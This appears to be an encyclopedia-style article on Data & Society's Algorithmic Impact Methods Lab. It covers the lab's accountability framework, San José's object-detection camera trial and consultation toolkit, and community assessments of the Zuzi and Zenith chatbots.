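# Data &amp; Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab)

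## The lab's founding and the 2021 report behind it

The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) is a research project at Data & Society, an independent nonprofit institute in New York that studies the social effects of data-driven technology and automation. The lab develops methods for algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a documented process for identifying how an automated system may affect people and who is accountable, ideally before the system goes into use. Conventional AIAs rely on checklists that an organisation fills in about its own system. AIMLab's researchers also involve the affected community, meaning the people on whom the system will be used or whose lives it will change, whether or not they use it themselves. The lab has documented three trial assessments, one of a city's street cameras and two of chatbots, and published a toolkit.

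### Launch, leaders and funding

Data & Society (2023) announced the lab on 10 May 2023. Jacob Metcalf directed the institute's AI on the Ground programme, whose researchers had already published on impact assessment and auditing. In an interview with the news outlet Semafor that day, he compared the lab's work to the environmental assessments that property developers are often legally required to complete before they build. Legislators had introduced several state and federal bills that would demand something similar of technology companies, but Metcalf said nobody knew how to do it. If the bills passed before anyone had tested a method, he said, the companies would "grade their own homework". He expected the lab to concentrate on high-stakes uses such as hiring, public benefits and criminal justice.

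This worry explains the lab's unusual purpose. Data & Society described the lab's core activity as developing, testing and spreading methods, and said that publishing assessments was not the main aim. A tested method gives a legislature something specific to require, whereas a published assessment informs people about one system. The institute acknowledged that an assessment does not prevent harm by itself and cannot cover every outcome, but said it can leave a public record of likely consequences as a starting point for debate.

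The Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment, two private grant-makers, paid for part of the work. On 12 July 2023 Data & Society (2023) named Tamara Kneese as project director. Kneese, who had worked on the environmental costs of software at Intel and the Green Software Foundation, joined Metcalf, Ranjit Singh and Meg Young on the team. Young took over as project director in or shortly before January 2025, when Kneese moved to lead the institute's new programme on climate and technology. The Australian research centre ADM+S (2025), which collaborates on the climate programme, republished the announcement of the change on 30 January.

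Young has since left the AIMLab post too, according to the staff profile, Data & Society's *Program Director, AI Civics*, and now directs AI Civics, a public education programme that Data & Society (2026) launched on 12 May 2026. The institute's description of the lab, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, lists no current director. It traces the project's ideas to a report and a conference paper that the same five researchers wrote in 2021.

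### Impact and harm

The report is Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, which Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh, Madeleine Clare Elish and Jacob Metcalf published in June 2021. They wanted to know what an AIA would have to contain before it could hold anyone to account, and they looked for the answer in fields with longer experience. They compared five kinds of assessment:

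- fiscal assessments, which estimate what a building development will do to a city's budget;
- environmental assessments;
- human rights assessments, which companies commission on their own operations;
- data protection assessments under European law;
- privacy assessments, which US federal agencies carry out on systems that handle personal information.

For each they read the laws, the history and examples of finished assessments.

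The central distinction in the 2021 report is between a harm and an impact. A harm is the damage that a person or group suffers, and an impact is the measurable stand-in for it that an assessment records. If a hiring algorithm makes more mistakes about women than about men, the difference in error rates is an impact, and the harm is a woman unfairly missing out on a job. Assessors need impacts because institutions cannot act together on a problem without a common way to describe it. An environmental assessment may record a pollutant in groundwater, but connecting that measurement to people's lives takes a chemist to explain how the poison travels, a clinician to explain what it does to the body and a psychologist to explain how it affects a child's learning.

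The impacts that an assessment measures can differ from the harms people suffer. In 2018 Facebook hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, after more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh and critics had accused the platform of helping to spread the hatred behind the violence. The consultants interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar and reported impacts on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. Data & Society's researchers point out that the word "refugee" does not appear in the assessment. The consultants had followed their field's accepted method, which measures impacts on rights and gave them no way to account for the mass flight that prompted the work.

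A second problem is that a system can cause harm both when it fails and when it works exactly as specified, which the five authors call the "specification dilemma". Their example is facial recognition. When the software is wrong, police arrest the wrong person, tenants cannot enter their own building and drivers lose access to the platform that pays them. When it is right, it can still deter people from joining a protest, and authorities often aim it at minorities who have long been under surveillance. A technical audit, which tests a system's performance without asking the people affected, can detect the errors but not people's fear of being recognised correctly, and a more accurate product would not relieve that fear.

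### The ten components

The 2021 report uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability to judge whether an assessment makes anyone accountable. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. By this definition, a company that audits itself is not accountable, however honest the audit, because it is both the actor and the forum. The report acknowledges that voluntary audits do some good.

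The 2021 report identifies ten components that every kind of impact assessment has, whether or not anyone chose them, and lists "failure modes" for each.

| Component | What it settles | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources of legitimacy | A law or a widely accepted norm gives the assessment its authority. | The law is too vague, or the responsible body lacks the money and staff to carry assessments out. |
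| Actors and forum | The actor builds or runs the system. The forum questions the actor and can demand changes. | One organisation fills both positions, or the forum has no power to compel anything. |
| Catalysing event | Some event, such as a public purchase, triggers the assessment. | Exemptions let organisations avoid it, or the trigger comes too late to alter the design. |
| Time frame | Assessors work before the system goes into use, after it, or repeatedly. | They begin before the design is settled, arrive after the damage, or never return. |
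| Public access | Outsiders can read the findings and the evidence. | The organisation keeps too much secret, or publishes something lay readers cannot follow. |
| Public consultation | Outsiders contribute evidence and objections during the assessment. | Organisers take people's time without pay, ignore their answers, or fail to reach the most vulnerable. |
| Method | Assessors estimate how the world with the system would differ from the world without it. | A checklist or purely technical test never engages with effects on actual people. |
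| Assessors | Someone distinct from both actor and forum does the work. | Assessors lack expertise or access to the design, or depend on the industry's goodwill. |
| Impacts | The parties agree on measurable stand-ins for harms. | A common measure leaves some harms out, or shows a problem without suggesting a remedy. |
| Harms and redress | The process connects impacts to real damage and to some way of putting it right. | Nobody assessed the harm, and the people who suffer it have no channel for reporting it. |

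One of the report's cases, a privacy assessment of a facial recognition system, illustrates most of the items on this list. In 2013 a US federal agency that handles visas and passports designed a program to compare applicants' photographs with images in counterterrorism databases. The assessment's legitimacy came from the E-Government Act of 2002, which required the agency to assess the effect on privacy, and from federal information security standards, which supplied the norms. The trigger was a new system that collected personal information. The agency's own chief information coordinator carried out the assessment alongside the developers, early enough in principle to influence the design. The method was to catalogue where the images came from, how the agency used and shared them, why it needed them, what privacy risks followed and how it would reduce them. The agency then posted the assessment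 on its website.

This was a respectable effort for a government assessment, but the components show where it was weak. The assessor worked for the actor. There was no forum apart from the general public and the possibility of fines under other laws. The impacts in such an assessment are largely consequences for the agency itself, such as penalties, lost public confidence or a cancelled project. If the software wrongly matched an applicant to a terrorism suspect, the harm to that person would have no obvious place in a catalogue of privacy risks. Nor would the harm to someone who never applied for fear of the comparison, which could occur even if the software made no mistake.

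The same analysis applies to AIAs that others had proposed before 2021. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst had discussed assessments for police software in 2017, and in 2018 the AI Now Institute, another research group in New York, set out a full framework for public agencies. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, the companion conference paper by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, calls AI Now's proposal an early entrant in the discussion. AI Now wanted New York's city government to make procurement, the process of choosing and buying a product, the trigger for an assessment that residents could read and comment on. Vendors would then have to reveal how their products worked. The Data & Society researchers think such a scheme mainly addresses secrecy in government. It does not itself find or prevent racial bias in policing, for example, but it gives campaigners information they can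 use to fight that bias in court or in public.

Canada's government had adopted some of the same ideas, but in a form that *Assembling Accountability* considers thin. Agencies there fill out an electronic questionnaire, with items such as whether a decision's effects are reversible, and receive a risk score. Critics objected that the questionnaire does not show how officials arrived at their answers or whether they had the expertise to give them. Canada's defence department also decided that it did not have to assess a tool used in diversity hiring because the tool did not make the final decision about a candidate, a manoeuvre described in the table's entry on exemptions.

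### Conditions for real accountability

*Assembling Accountability* does not recommend one arrangement of the ten components. It argues that an AIA achieves accountability only when it keeps the impacts it measures as close as possible to actual harms, when a broad range of participants agree on how to arrange the components, and when it addresses each component's failure modes. It therefore argues that no single process will suit every system or field.

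The 2021 report's best evidence that agreement matters is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which experts had examined at length. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It computes a score from police, school and welfare records, sometimes covering several generations of a family. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether its predictions were equally accurate across groups. Two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, considered whether it was better than the alternatives, assuming that families would mostly experience an investigation as support. Virginia Eubanks interviewed families and found that some avoided asking the county for help because each contact left a record that might raise their score. She also argued that the score predicts how officials will respond to a family, based on their past responses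 to similar families, rather than whether a child will be harmed.

The five authors remark that a reader of these accounts might think they described different systems. They conclude that more audits will not settle such a conflict and that only a forum with recognised authority can, by deciding how to weigh different kinds of evidence. This is persuasive about statistics and ethics, which answer different questions. It is less persuasive about the disagreement between Eubanks and the ethicists, which was partly about how families experience contact with the agency, a factual question that more fieldwork could have helped answer without a forum.

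The companion paper, which appeared at a computing conference in March 2021, supplies the theory. Metcalf and colleagues argue that impacts and accountability are "co-constructed", meaning that each is created through the other. People must agree on who is responsible for what before they can measure an impact, because an effect that no one has to answer for goes unrecorded. They also need an agreed description of what an organisation has done before they can hold it responsible. The model is environmental law. Since 1970, American agencies, courts and scholars have argued over which effects of a project its developer must report, and these disputes have produced a list that now runs from sediment in rivers to damage to archaeological sites.

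*Assembling Accountability* adds that "constructed" does not mean unreal, but argues that this construction creates a logical problem, which it calls the assessor's regress. Detecting a system's harms requires an AIA, and the AIA was adequate if it detected those harms. But the only way to find out which harms there were to detect is to conduct an AIA. Assessors therefore cannot be certain that an assessment has covered everything.

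For Metcalf and colleagues, the regress ends in practice when a legitimate forum and the other parties agree that an assessment is complete enough. No party can decide this alone. A regulator lacks access to affected communities and to much technical knowledge. A company tends to define compliance in its own favour and relies on measurements it already takes. Outside auditors and journalists can expose harms, but they seldom see how a system is designed and cannot order changes to it. People who live with a system often know its harms best, and Metcalf and colleagues want assessors to treat that knowledge as expertise and pay for it.

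Agreement ends the regress, but it doesn't prove that the assessment was right, and its terms reflect the relative power of the parties. *Assembling Accountability* acknowledges that the people who suffer most are the least likely to show up in the measurements and have the least power over the process. It does not provide a procedure by which a tenant and a software company could reach a fair consensus. AIMLab opened two years later to find such procedures by trying them.

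### From assessment to engagement

The lab reported on its first year in Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, an essay dated 18 September 2024. Its researchers had been adapting participatory action research, in which the people being studied help frame the questions and use the results. They worked with government, nonprofit and corporate partners, and also studied how technology companies measure their carbon emissions. Much of what they learned concerned budgets, contracts and schedules, though they had expected to learn about evaluation methods.

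Almost every trial assessment took far longer than planned. In one, the product changed drastically twenty minutes before the first workshop with participants. In others, the partner's staff lost their jobs partway through or rushed because their contracts were about to end, and their knowledge of the project left with them. The researchers had to win the trust of developers, even though they sometimes brought them unwelcome findings. They also had to win the trust of community-based organisations, the local groups that represent affected communities and through which the lab recruits participants. Some participants wondered why anyone needed AI for the task. In one city, residents wanted the workshops to teach them about AI, not just to have them evaluate a system for the city.

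For these reasons the team began to call its work "impact engagement" instead of "impact assessment", which suggests a one-time document. The researchers had come to believe that one or two workshops are not enough, even when the technical team accepts every recommendation, and that communities need a lasting part in decisions about a system, including the option of refusing it. They admit that they often have no final say in what a partner does. By the standard of the 2021 report, this is a serious gap, because residents who can advise a developer but cannot compel it are not yet a forum in Bovens's sense, whatever the activity is called.

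The lab also refuses to endorse a system or certify it as safe because, it says, no one can know the full range of a system's consequences. This is a practical form of the assessor's regress. The researchers say they experiment with their partners rather than act as consultants, and they may or may not publish an assessment at the end.

Although the lab does not issue certificates, an organisation could treat its presence as one. The Data & Society team asks whether its involvement reduces harm or inadvertently lends approval to harmful systems. As one precaution, the researchers fill in a template before they accept a partner, which requires them to discuss who will hold power over decisions and whether the project is too risky to join. They also report that an outsider's presence allowed some partners to slow an assessment down, say no, or argue for abolition. The essay does not identify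 those partners or the systems, so readers cannot tell whether any system was changed or abandoned as a result.

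## San José's street cameras and the toolkit for public agencies

AIMLab's first trial assessment covered street cameras that the city of San José, California, was testing. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether object-detection software, which identifies chosen types of objects in images, could automate enforcement of a 72-hour limit on street parking. The lab helped the city's privacy staff consult residents about the test and later published its method as a toolkit for other agencies.

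### The camera trial

The trial ran from December 2023 to July 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the city's results, *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Staff mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle, drove it through District 10 in the south of the city and gave the footage to four vendors, whose software tried to recognise objects in it. The City of San José's *Detecting Road Issues and Debris in San José*, a planning document, lists six kinds: dumped rubbish, graffiti, potholes, parking violations, tent encampments and lived-in vehicles.

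Residents call the city thousands of times a year about vehicles that look abandoned. Khaled Tawfik, who runs the information technology department, said the city wanted to know which of these vehicles people were living in so it could send homeless outreach teams. The Star's *This US city is using AI to detect homeless camps* (2024) reported in April that, according to Tawfik, the department was not sharing information with the police during the trial.

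San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* page banned staff from using the footage to identify individuals, investigate immigration status or monitor people engaged in legal activity, and promised that identifying details would be blurred or deleted within a month. But the police could ask for stored footage. The rules, as updated in April 2024, authorised pictures of parking violations and abandoned vehicles but didn't mention tents or lived-in vehicles, although the software was meant to detect both.

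The planning document has a similar gap. It is a template for other governments, with San José's answers filled in as an example. The question about whom to involve suggests the people the system will affect, but San José's staff named the transport department, their own department and the lawyers. They said that mistakes by the software might leave potholes and rubbish on the street for longer, and they noticed that it might mistake older cars in poorer areas for abandoned ones. They did not discuss what might happen to someone whose car the software correctly recognised as a home, which is the kind of harm the 2021 report's "specification dilemma" describes.

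In April 2024 the software was right about 70% of the time for lived-in RVs (recreational vehicles) but only 10–15% of the time for lived-in cars. The federal summary gives 70% and 12.5%, compared with 97% for potholes and 88% for rubbish. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish occupied cars that the software missed from empty ones that it flagged, and these errors would have different consequences. The software also could not reliably detect 72-hour parking violations, the council's original task for it, because it lost track of vehicles that had moved slightly.

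### The consultation

The city's privacy office expected objections and had already begun working with AIMLab when the press took an interest. It prioritised four groups that research suggested such systems might affect disproportionately: people experiencing homelessness, bicycle commuters, Black residents and immigrants. Two community-based organisations, Amigos de Guadalupe and the Vietnamese American Organization, took part in sessions held in Spanish and Vietnamese with interpreters present. Participants heard how object detection works, discussed their concerns and asked the privacy staff questions. The city separately consulted Destination: Home and the Lived Experience Advisory Board of Silicon Valley about homelessness. These details come from *Gear Shift* (Young, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the city's March 2025 status report.

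The account names no organisation of cyclists or Black residents, although both groups were on the priority list. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the lab heard mostly from people working for immigrant rights, while the city itself approached the organisations representing homeless people. Much of what the lab learned about homelessness therefore probably came from people who were not sleeping in the vehicles.

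Many participants feared that the city would use the software to penalise people instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people to services. They also talked about high rents, long waiting lists for shelters and the lack of mental health support, and asked whether the city was doing enough to prevent displacement. Better software would not have resolved these concerns. *Our Pilots*, Data & Society's summary of the trial assessments, lists the criminalisation of homelessness among the risks that technical audits alone would miss.

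### The Guardian's story and the change of scope

The consultation was still under way in 2024 when the Guardian put the camera trial on its front page. The reporter, Todd Feathers, wrote that no other American city had tried automated surveillance of homelessness. The Tech Equity Collaborative in Oakland called the trial dystopian, and city staff told the news site SFGate that they would reassess it. The city then dropped lived-in vehicles, encampments and "vehicle blight" as targets and turned to road safety, which residents had raised as a priority during the assessment. *San José applies AI to improve street safety* (Andrews, 2024) reported in August that the city described the next phase as a search for road hazards such as dumped objects and cars parked in bike lanes. The Toyota Mobility Foundation was paying $260,000 for this phase.

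Meg Young co-wrote two explanations for the change. In *Gear Shift*, published in June 2025, she and her colleagues say that the sessions with community organisations helped to narrow the uses the city was considering, and that the feedback played "a key role" in limiting them to road safety. In October 2025, Young and Kneese gave more of the credit to the Guardian, writing that it had raised many of the same concerns as the residents but had more success in getting the city to respond.

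The October account is more convincing, partly because it counts against the lab's own method. It also fits the timing, since the city was still testing the detection of lived-in vehicles in mid-April 2024, months after the trial began. But neither account gives much weight to more ordinary reasons. The software could hardly recognise a lived-in car. The U.S. Department of Transportation says the city removed encampments and graffiti from the trial because of limited capacity as well as privacy concerns, and graffiti was not what had alarmed the public. A road safety grant also gave the city a reason to concentrate on that area. The press probably led the city to give up the most contentious uses when it did. The consultation more likely influenced what the city chose to do instead.

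Young and Kneese make four recommendations to future assessors. Assessors should report directly to senior decision-makers, who have an interest in avoiding scandal. Assessors should regard a slower project as a benefit, because it gives staff time to hear residents and reconsider. They should hold sessions in public and publish early findings, while keeping some sessions private for the people most at risk. And they should work with journalists and advocacy groups, for instance by briefing reporters or timing publications together.

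The last recommendation conflicts with how the lab gets access. An agency shows assessors an unfinished system because it trusts them, and it may not do so again if they take their findings to a newspaper. Young and Kneese acknowledge this. Their partners in the city support the advice to work in public, and said that an earlier, public assessment could have addressed some of the concerns in the Guardian's article. It might have done so by changing the trial, or only by making the city's explanation available sooner.

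### Whether the change lasted

On 29 September 2025 the city announced the results of the first phase in a press release, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (City of San José, 2025), which described cameras "trained to spot parking violations, illegal dumping, potholes, and lived-in vehicles". The same day, local television reporter Dorsey (2025) said in *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions* that the city was keeping its roads clear of "illegal dumping, lived-in vehicles and potholes".

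This looks like a reversal, but the evidence for one is weak. The sentence in the release introduces a project "first launched in 2023" and may describe what the cameras were originally used to detect. The release's account of the second phase mentions bike lanes, sidewalks, construction signs and traffic cones. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* gives that phase's results for potholes, dumping, debris and vegetation, but does not mention lived-in vehicles. According to the article, the system found nearly 70% of issues before residents reported them. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes*, written by a fellow working in city hall, describes plans to ask residents across the city what else the cameras should detect.

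So the narrower scope seems to have survived in practice, but the published rules do not guarantee it. They still authorise detecting parking violations and abandoned vehicles, and they do not prohibit detecting vehicles that people live in. The software could also still detect encampments, even though they have been removed from the list of targets. The federal summary records concerns that the rubbish detector might mistake an encampment for debris, and a crew sent to clear it could remove someone's belongings.

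The city also targeted lived-in vehicles without using the cameras. In November 2024, the Office of Mayor Matt Mahan's *San José to Launch Pilot Program Addressing Oversized and Lived-in Vehicles* (2024) announced that transport staff had spent two months counting such vehicles by hand to prepare for stricter monitoring and enforcement of parking rules. The City of San José's June 2026 memo, *Parking and Lived-In Vehicle Enforcement* (2026), describes officers driving down every street to find vehicles whose registration expired more than six months ago. Residents had worried about what the city would do to people living in vehicles. An assessment could help change the software, but the enforcement policy was outside its scope.

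### How the toolkit works

The toolkit draws on 18 months of trials and gives agencies templates, scripts and slides for running a similar consultation themselves. The first edition carries a 2024 copyright notice, and the second, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, came out in May 2026. Both are for organisations without large technical teams and advise them to begin while they are still defining the problem. For San José, that would have been July 2023, after the council had asked about parking but before the trial began.

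An agency begins by using the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan*, a questionnaire, to decide whom to invite. Staff name the system and list groups that seldom take part in the agency's decisions about technology. They look up whether the underlying technique has worked less well for some people than for others, and add any groups that matter locally. They then choose at least three groups and find organisations that represent them. The best partners have direct contact with the people they serve, full-time staff and an interest in policy.

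The lab illustrates the point with a healthcare algorithm that used past spending to estimate medical need. The algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients, who were sicker than white patients at the same level of spending. The lab argues that patients' groups would probably have asked the right questions if the insurer had explained the algorithm to them first.

In San José, the questionnaire would have led staff to consider Black residents and wheelchair users, because researchers have found computer vision less accurate for both. People living in cars would have been easier to miss. Even accurate cameras could put them at risk, so they would have been listed only if staff thought of them as a neglected or locally important group.

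The second step is a 90-minute introductory session on AI, where experts answer questions. It is meant to give people enough background to discuss a system without telling them what to worry about. The San José sessions combined an overview of object detection with the discussion of it. A separate introduction would have given participants time to think before the city asked for their opinions.

The next step is a discussion of impacts, for which the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Session 2 Run of Show* uses an object detection trial as its example. City staff take five to seven minutes to explain the problem, the technology and where they will use it. Participants then have ten minutes for first reactions and fifteen each for their hopes, their concerns and their expectations about the data, including who can see it and how long the city keeps it. If San José had held this discussion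 before December 2023, residents could have objected to police access to stored footage while staff were still writing the rules. The outreach plan promises input on "whether and how" to use the system, but none of the prompts is directly about whether the city should use it at all.

Staff then analyse the recordings and notes for the main questions, concerns and personal experiences. They treat these as priorities for measurement and bring the results back to the groups at a final session. In San José, for example, the fear of punishment could have led to a count of how many vehicles flagged by the software later received a parking ticket and how many received a visit from an outreach worker.

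Finally, the agency fills in a report, which the lab recommends publishing and sending to the participants. San José's status report appeared in spring 2025, months after the first phase ended. An earlier report would have made residents' objections public before a journalist did.

### Costs, limits and the 2026 edition

The toolkit does not estimate costs, but it lists what an agency needs. Each community organisation has two 90-minute sessions, so the minimum of three organisations requires nine hours of meetings before the final feedback. The agency also has to find an accessible room and interpreters, pay the organisations, give participants gift cards, and provide food and childcare options. It needs enough time to prepare and someone to answer questions from the public afterwards. If staff want to leave something out, the lab suggests that they first ask why they cannot do it and whether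 they could address it elsewhere.

The method does not measure the changes a system causes, so it would not have produced the 12.5% figure in San José, which came from the city's technical tests. In the terms of the 2021 report, the toolkit helps an agency learn about possible harms and decide which impacts to measure, but someone else must measure them. It covers public consultation and public access well, but the other components of accountability less fully. In particular, the agency that runs the consultation also decides how to respond to it.

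Data & Society produced the 2026 edition with the GovAI Coalition, through which governments share advice on AI and, eventually, data. San José officials helped establish the coalition, which went public in March 2024. Its members include the state of Colorado and local governments in California, Minnesota, Oregon, Texas and Washington, according to Fortune (2025). The partnership lets the lab reach agencies that might use its method.

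The two editions follow much the same process. According to Data & Society, the first offered a choice between an introductory lecture and a 45-minute workshop on using ChatGPT. The new edition drops the workshop, adds a template for data analysis and supplies the report in short and full versions. It also replaces the term "PR emergency" with "crisis response".

A less obvious change is in which people the toolkit puts at the centre of the process. A "core tenet" of *Start Here*, Data & Society's guide in the first edition, was that agencies should evaluate AI with vulnerable and marginalised people in mind. The guide compared this to cutting ramps into kerbs for wheelchair users, which also helps parents with pushchairs. The 2026 introduction refers instead to constituents and the people most likely to be affected. Agencies may find this easier to adopt, but it gives them less reason to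 seek out people who are hard to reach and whom other residents complain about, such as those living in vehicles.

### Asking before procurement

*Gear Shift* argues for consulting the public even before an agency has chosen a kind of technology. Young and colleagues wrote it after a two-day workshop in New York in October 2024 and a series of online discussions with the GovAI Coalition. In their account of procurement, an agency sets a goal, translates it into functions that a company can sell, and writes a request for bids. Those decisions are often fixed by the time the agency consults the public. A city that has set out to measure traffic on a street may never learn that residents there are more worried about pedestrians' safety.

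The primer's main example is an app that verifies visits by home care workers paid by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The developers assumed that care happens inside the home, so a trip to buy groceries could register as an exception and delay a worker's pay. Disability organisations and unions had warned federal and state agencies about such harms, but the federal guidance did not address their concerns.

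Young and colleagues want consultation to come before trials as well as purchases, because a trial often lets an agency use a product without the checks of formal procurement. San José, for example, had chosen object detection for its cameras and listed tents among the targets before residents could question the idea. An open discussion in July 2023 might have started with why people were living in vehicles, and might not have led to cameras.

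Many activists at the workshop rejected the primer's premise. They feared that consultation gives governments a "permission structure" for buying what they already intended to buy, and that officials treat attendance as consent. Several had experience with local laws, based on an American Civil Liberties Union model, that require public input and a council vote on surveillance technology. Protests led San Diego to shut down its camera-equipped streetlights in 2020. The city then passed such a law, set up a privacy board, and in 2024 brought the streetlights back with licence plate readers added.

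That is a serious objection, though the record is mixed. Advocates in some other cities say these laws have considerably slowed the adoption of surveillance systems. Long Beach, California, pays residents to define a problem, evaluate bids and choose the vendor, a power that nobody in San José's sessions had. The activists' criticism applies most strongly where an agency asks for opinions but makes every decision itself, which the toolkit allows.

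Data & Society asks agencies to report their use of the toolkit through an online form, but neither edition names an agency that has used it. Even San José, where the lab had tried out the method, organised its outreach differently in 2025. Lizzette Arias of US Ignite, a nonprofit that supports the city's project, describes two webinars aimed at groups such as bicycle clubs, an information table at a street festival and an online survey. Residents' comments led the team to put more emphasis on bike lanes. Early survey results suggested that people were comfortable with AI as long as humans oversaw it. However, the finished system, as Arias describes it, does not need a person to verify what the software detects.

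## Two chatbots and the study of red-teaming

AIMLab's other two trial assessments dealt with chatbots, one from a South African nonprofit and the other from an American company. Both developers mainly wanted advice on improving their product. The vendors in San José had a short list of objects for their software to recognise, but people can type anything into a chatbot, so nobody can list every way it may fail them. The lab and its partners therefore asked participants to come up with the situations to test.

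### Zuzi and the fictional survivor

Kwanele, a nonprofit that helps survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa report crimes and seek justice, began by supporting people one at a time over WhatsApp. It could not do this after hours or for large numbers of people, so it developed Zuzi, a web chatbot that runs on a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report*, Zuzi's main purpose is to explain how to find legal help, apply for a protection order or pursue a prosecution. The Mozilla Foundation, a partner in the assessment, says Kwanele had a broader ambition for the chatbot and saw it as a legal analyst, a crisis social worker and a mental health therapist.

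The assessment ran from November 2023 to February 2024. Bogdana Rakova of Mozilla led the team, Kwanele's staff guided the small-group discussions, and AIMLab's Meg Young and Tamara Kneese helped write the research questions and design the sessions. The 27 participants included eight social workers and other service providers, seven AI researchers and students, six survivors, two police officers and two members of LGBTQ+ communities. Kwanele invited them from its own network.

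They met online for two two-hour workshops. In the first, small groups worked through five scenarios in which a fictional survivor turns to a chatbot for help. They imagined what this person would ask, what the chatbot might answer and which answer would be most useful. Each story then took an unexpected turn, and the groups discussed what might go wrong and what a better outcome would have been. In the second workshop, participants invented their own characters, put those characters' questions to Zuzi and compared the replies with what they had hoped for. Using fictional characters let survivors draw on their experience without having to recount it. Mozilla wanted the exercise to produce a list of things Kwanele's technical team could keep checking once Zuzi was in use.

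Zuzi repeated itself, gave irrelevant answers, struggled with slang and often missed regional differences in the law. It told users not to share personal details but also asked for their location. Other problems came from users' circumstances. An abuser might read a survivor's phone, delete conversations or notice that she was using the phone more. Families often share devices. A power cut could end a conversation halfway, and retelling her story could retraumatise her. Participants found the advice to "talk to someone you trust" condescending, since many survivors have no such person or depend on the abuser for money.

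Some of them found Zuzi's manner comforting, "like an older sister with legal knowledge", but one person felt judged by questions that resembled a police interrogation. Many wanted above all to be heard, so a quick referral to another service felt dismissive. Some doubted that AI was the right tool for such situations, a concern that better wording could not resolve.

The workshops were in English and did not include rural survivors outside Kwanele's network, frontline health workers or minors, although many of the scenarios involved children in crisis. These gaps are serious because participants thought Zuzi might be especially useful to rural people who live far from a lawyer or counsellor.

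Kwanele promised to make the answers easier to read, revise the definitions of abuse and consent, and review how Zuzi handled regional questions. It also explored ways to keep referrals up to date, let users report errors, and collect less location data. But it made no formal changes during the assessment. Data & Society says the developers may not have been prepared for the deeper question of whether to use a chatbot for this purpose.

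### What became of Zuzi

Kwanele changed its name to Gender Rights in Tech (GRIT) and kept testing its chatbot, Zuzi. In July 2024 it showed Zuzi to staff and students at the University of Cape Town and asked for feedback (Julius, 2024, *GRIT introduces AI chatbot to UCT staff and students*). Participants in the original workshops had wanted Zuzi to learn the vocabulary of sex workers, and *SA*, a Gender Links news item, describes a later development workshop with sex workers. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Zuzi AI* (2025), Zuzi was available in South African languages on WhatsApp, Facebook and the web by 2025, and more than 2,000 people, including migrants and rural residents, had helped create it.

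In November 2025, GRIT was about to add Zuzi to its mobile app, which had 13,000 users and already included an emergency button and storage for evidence. The BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy* reports that men also used the chatbot during testing, including some violent men who wanted help with their anger. The 2024 workshops had considered abusers mainly as a danger to Zuzi's users.

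GRIT has reached several groups that the assessment missed, but it consulted so many other people that nobody can tell how much the two workshops contributed. Doubts about a chatbot's suitability also remain. Lisa Vetten, a South African specialist in gender-based violence, told the BBC that she worried about chatbots giving women very confident answers to legal problems, and she said that chatbots cannot replace human counselling.

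### Zenith and the students

Zenith offered tarot readings, astrology, relationship advice and help with stress through a set of artificial personas. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* does not name Zenith's developer, which belongs to a private equity firm and also connects paying customers with human psychics and life coaches. The lab recruited 28 undergraduates at a private university in San Francisco, most of them media studies students taking a class on digital cultures, because they resembled the young users the developer wanted to attract.

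The students worked together to find Zenith's weaknesses, a form of red-teaming. In the first of two online workshops, a facilitator shared a screen and typed in the group's suggestions. The company then trained and added more personas, which the students tested in the second workshop, alone or in small groups. They looked at how easy Zenith was to use, whether its answers were accurate and how well its safeguards worked, then discussed their hopes and concerns.

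The students worried that people would get into the habit of consulting Zenith instead of friends, family or professionals. They wanted to know who could see their conversations, whether the company might sell them, and what would happen if someone mentioned self-harm or abuse. Yet they often felt more comfortable telling private things to the chatbot than to a stranger, partly because they were used to ChatGPT. This makes the privacy problem worse, because people may confide in the chatbot even when they know the risk. The students remained open to using Zenith as a spiritual guide.

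The company treated the sessions mainly as user-experience testing, which studies whether customers find a product pleasant and easy to use. It concentrated on refining the personas and planned to unlock new ones over time to keep people coming back. This could encourage the dependency the students feared. Data & Society concludes that a company in a hurry to launch may use a community's criticism as free product research.

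Zenith's product manager, who represented the company in the assessment, later said that colleagues had discussed common-sense safeguards but that these were pushed aside in the pursuit of quick returns. The manager called the researchers' written findings "empowering as leverage in internal discussions". The assessment helped an employee who already shared the concerns, but the case report describes no safeguard that management adopted as a result.

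The lab also left out the company's human psychics, an important part of the affected community. They might lose work to Zenith whether or not they ever used it, but nobody consulted them. The lab did not include younger teenagers or older adults either.

### What a technical audit would have missed

In its summary of the three trial assessments, Data & Society says that participants identified risks "that technical audits alone would miss", including the retraumatisation of survivors and dependency on wellness chatbots. But neither chatbot report mentions a technical audit of the same system, so the claim is a judgement about what one would have found. A proper test would have compared the risks that auditors and a community group found when working separately on the same version of Zuzi.

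A competent auditor could have found many of the faults. Asking the same question in different words would have shown that Zuzi's answers were inconsistent, and a lawyer could have checked its answers for each region. Someone reading the privacy messages would have noticed the contradiction about location. Auditors also routinely check how chatbots respond to users in crisis.

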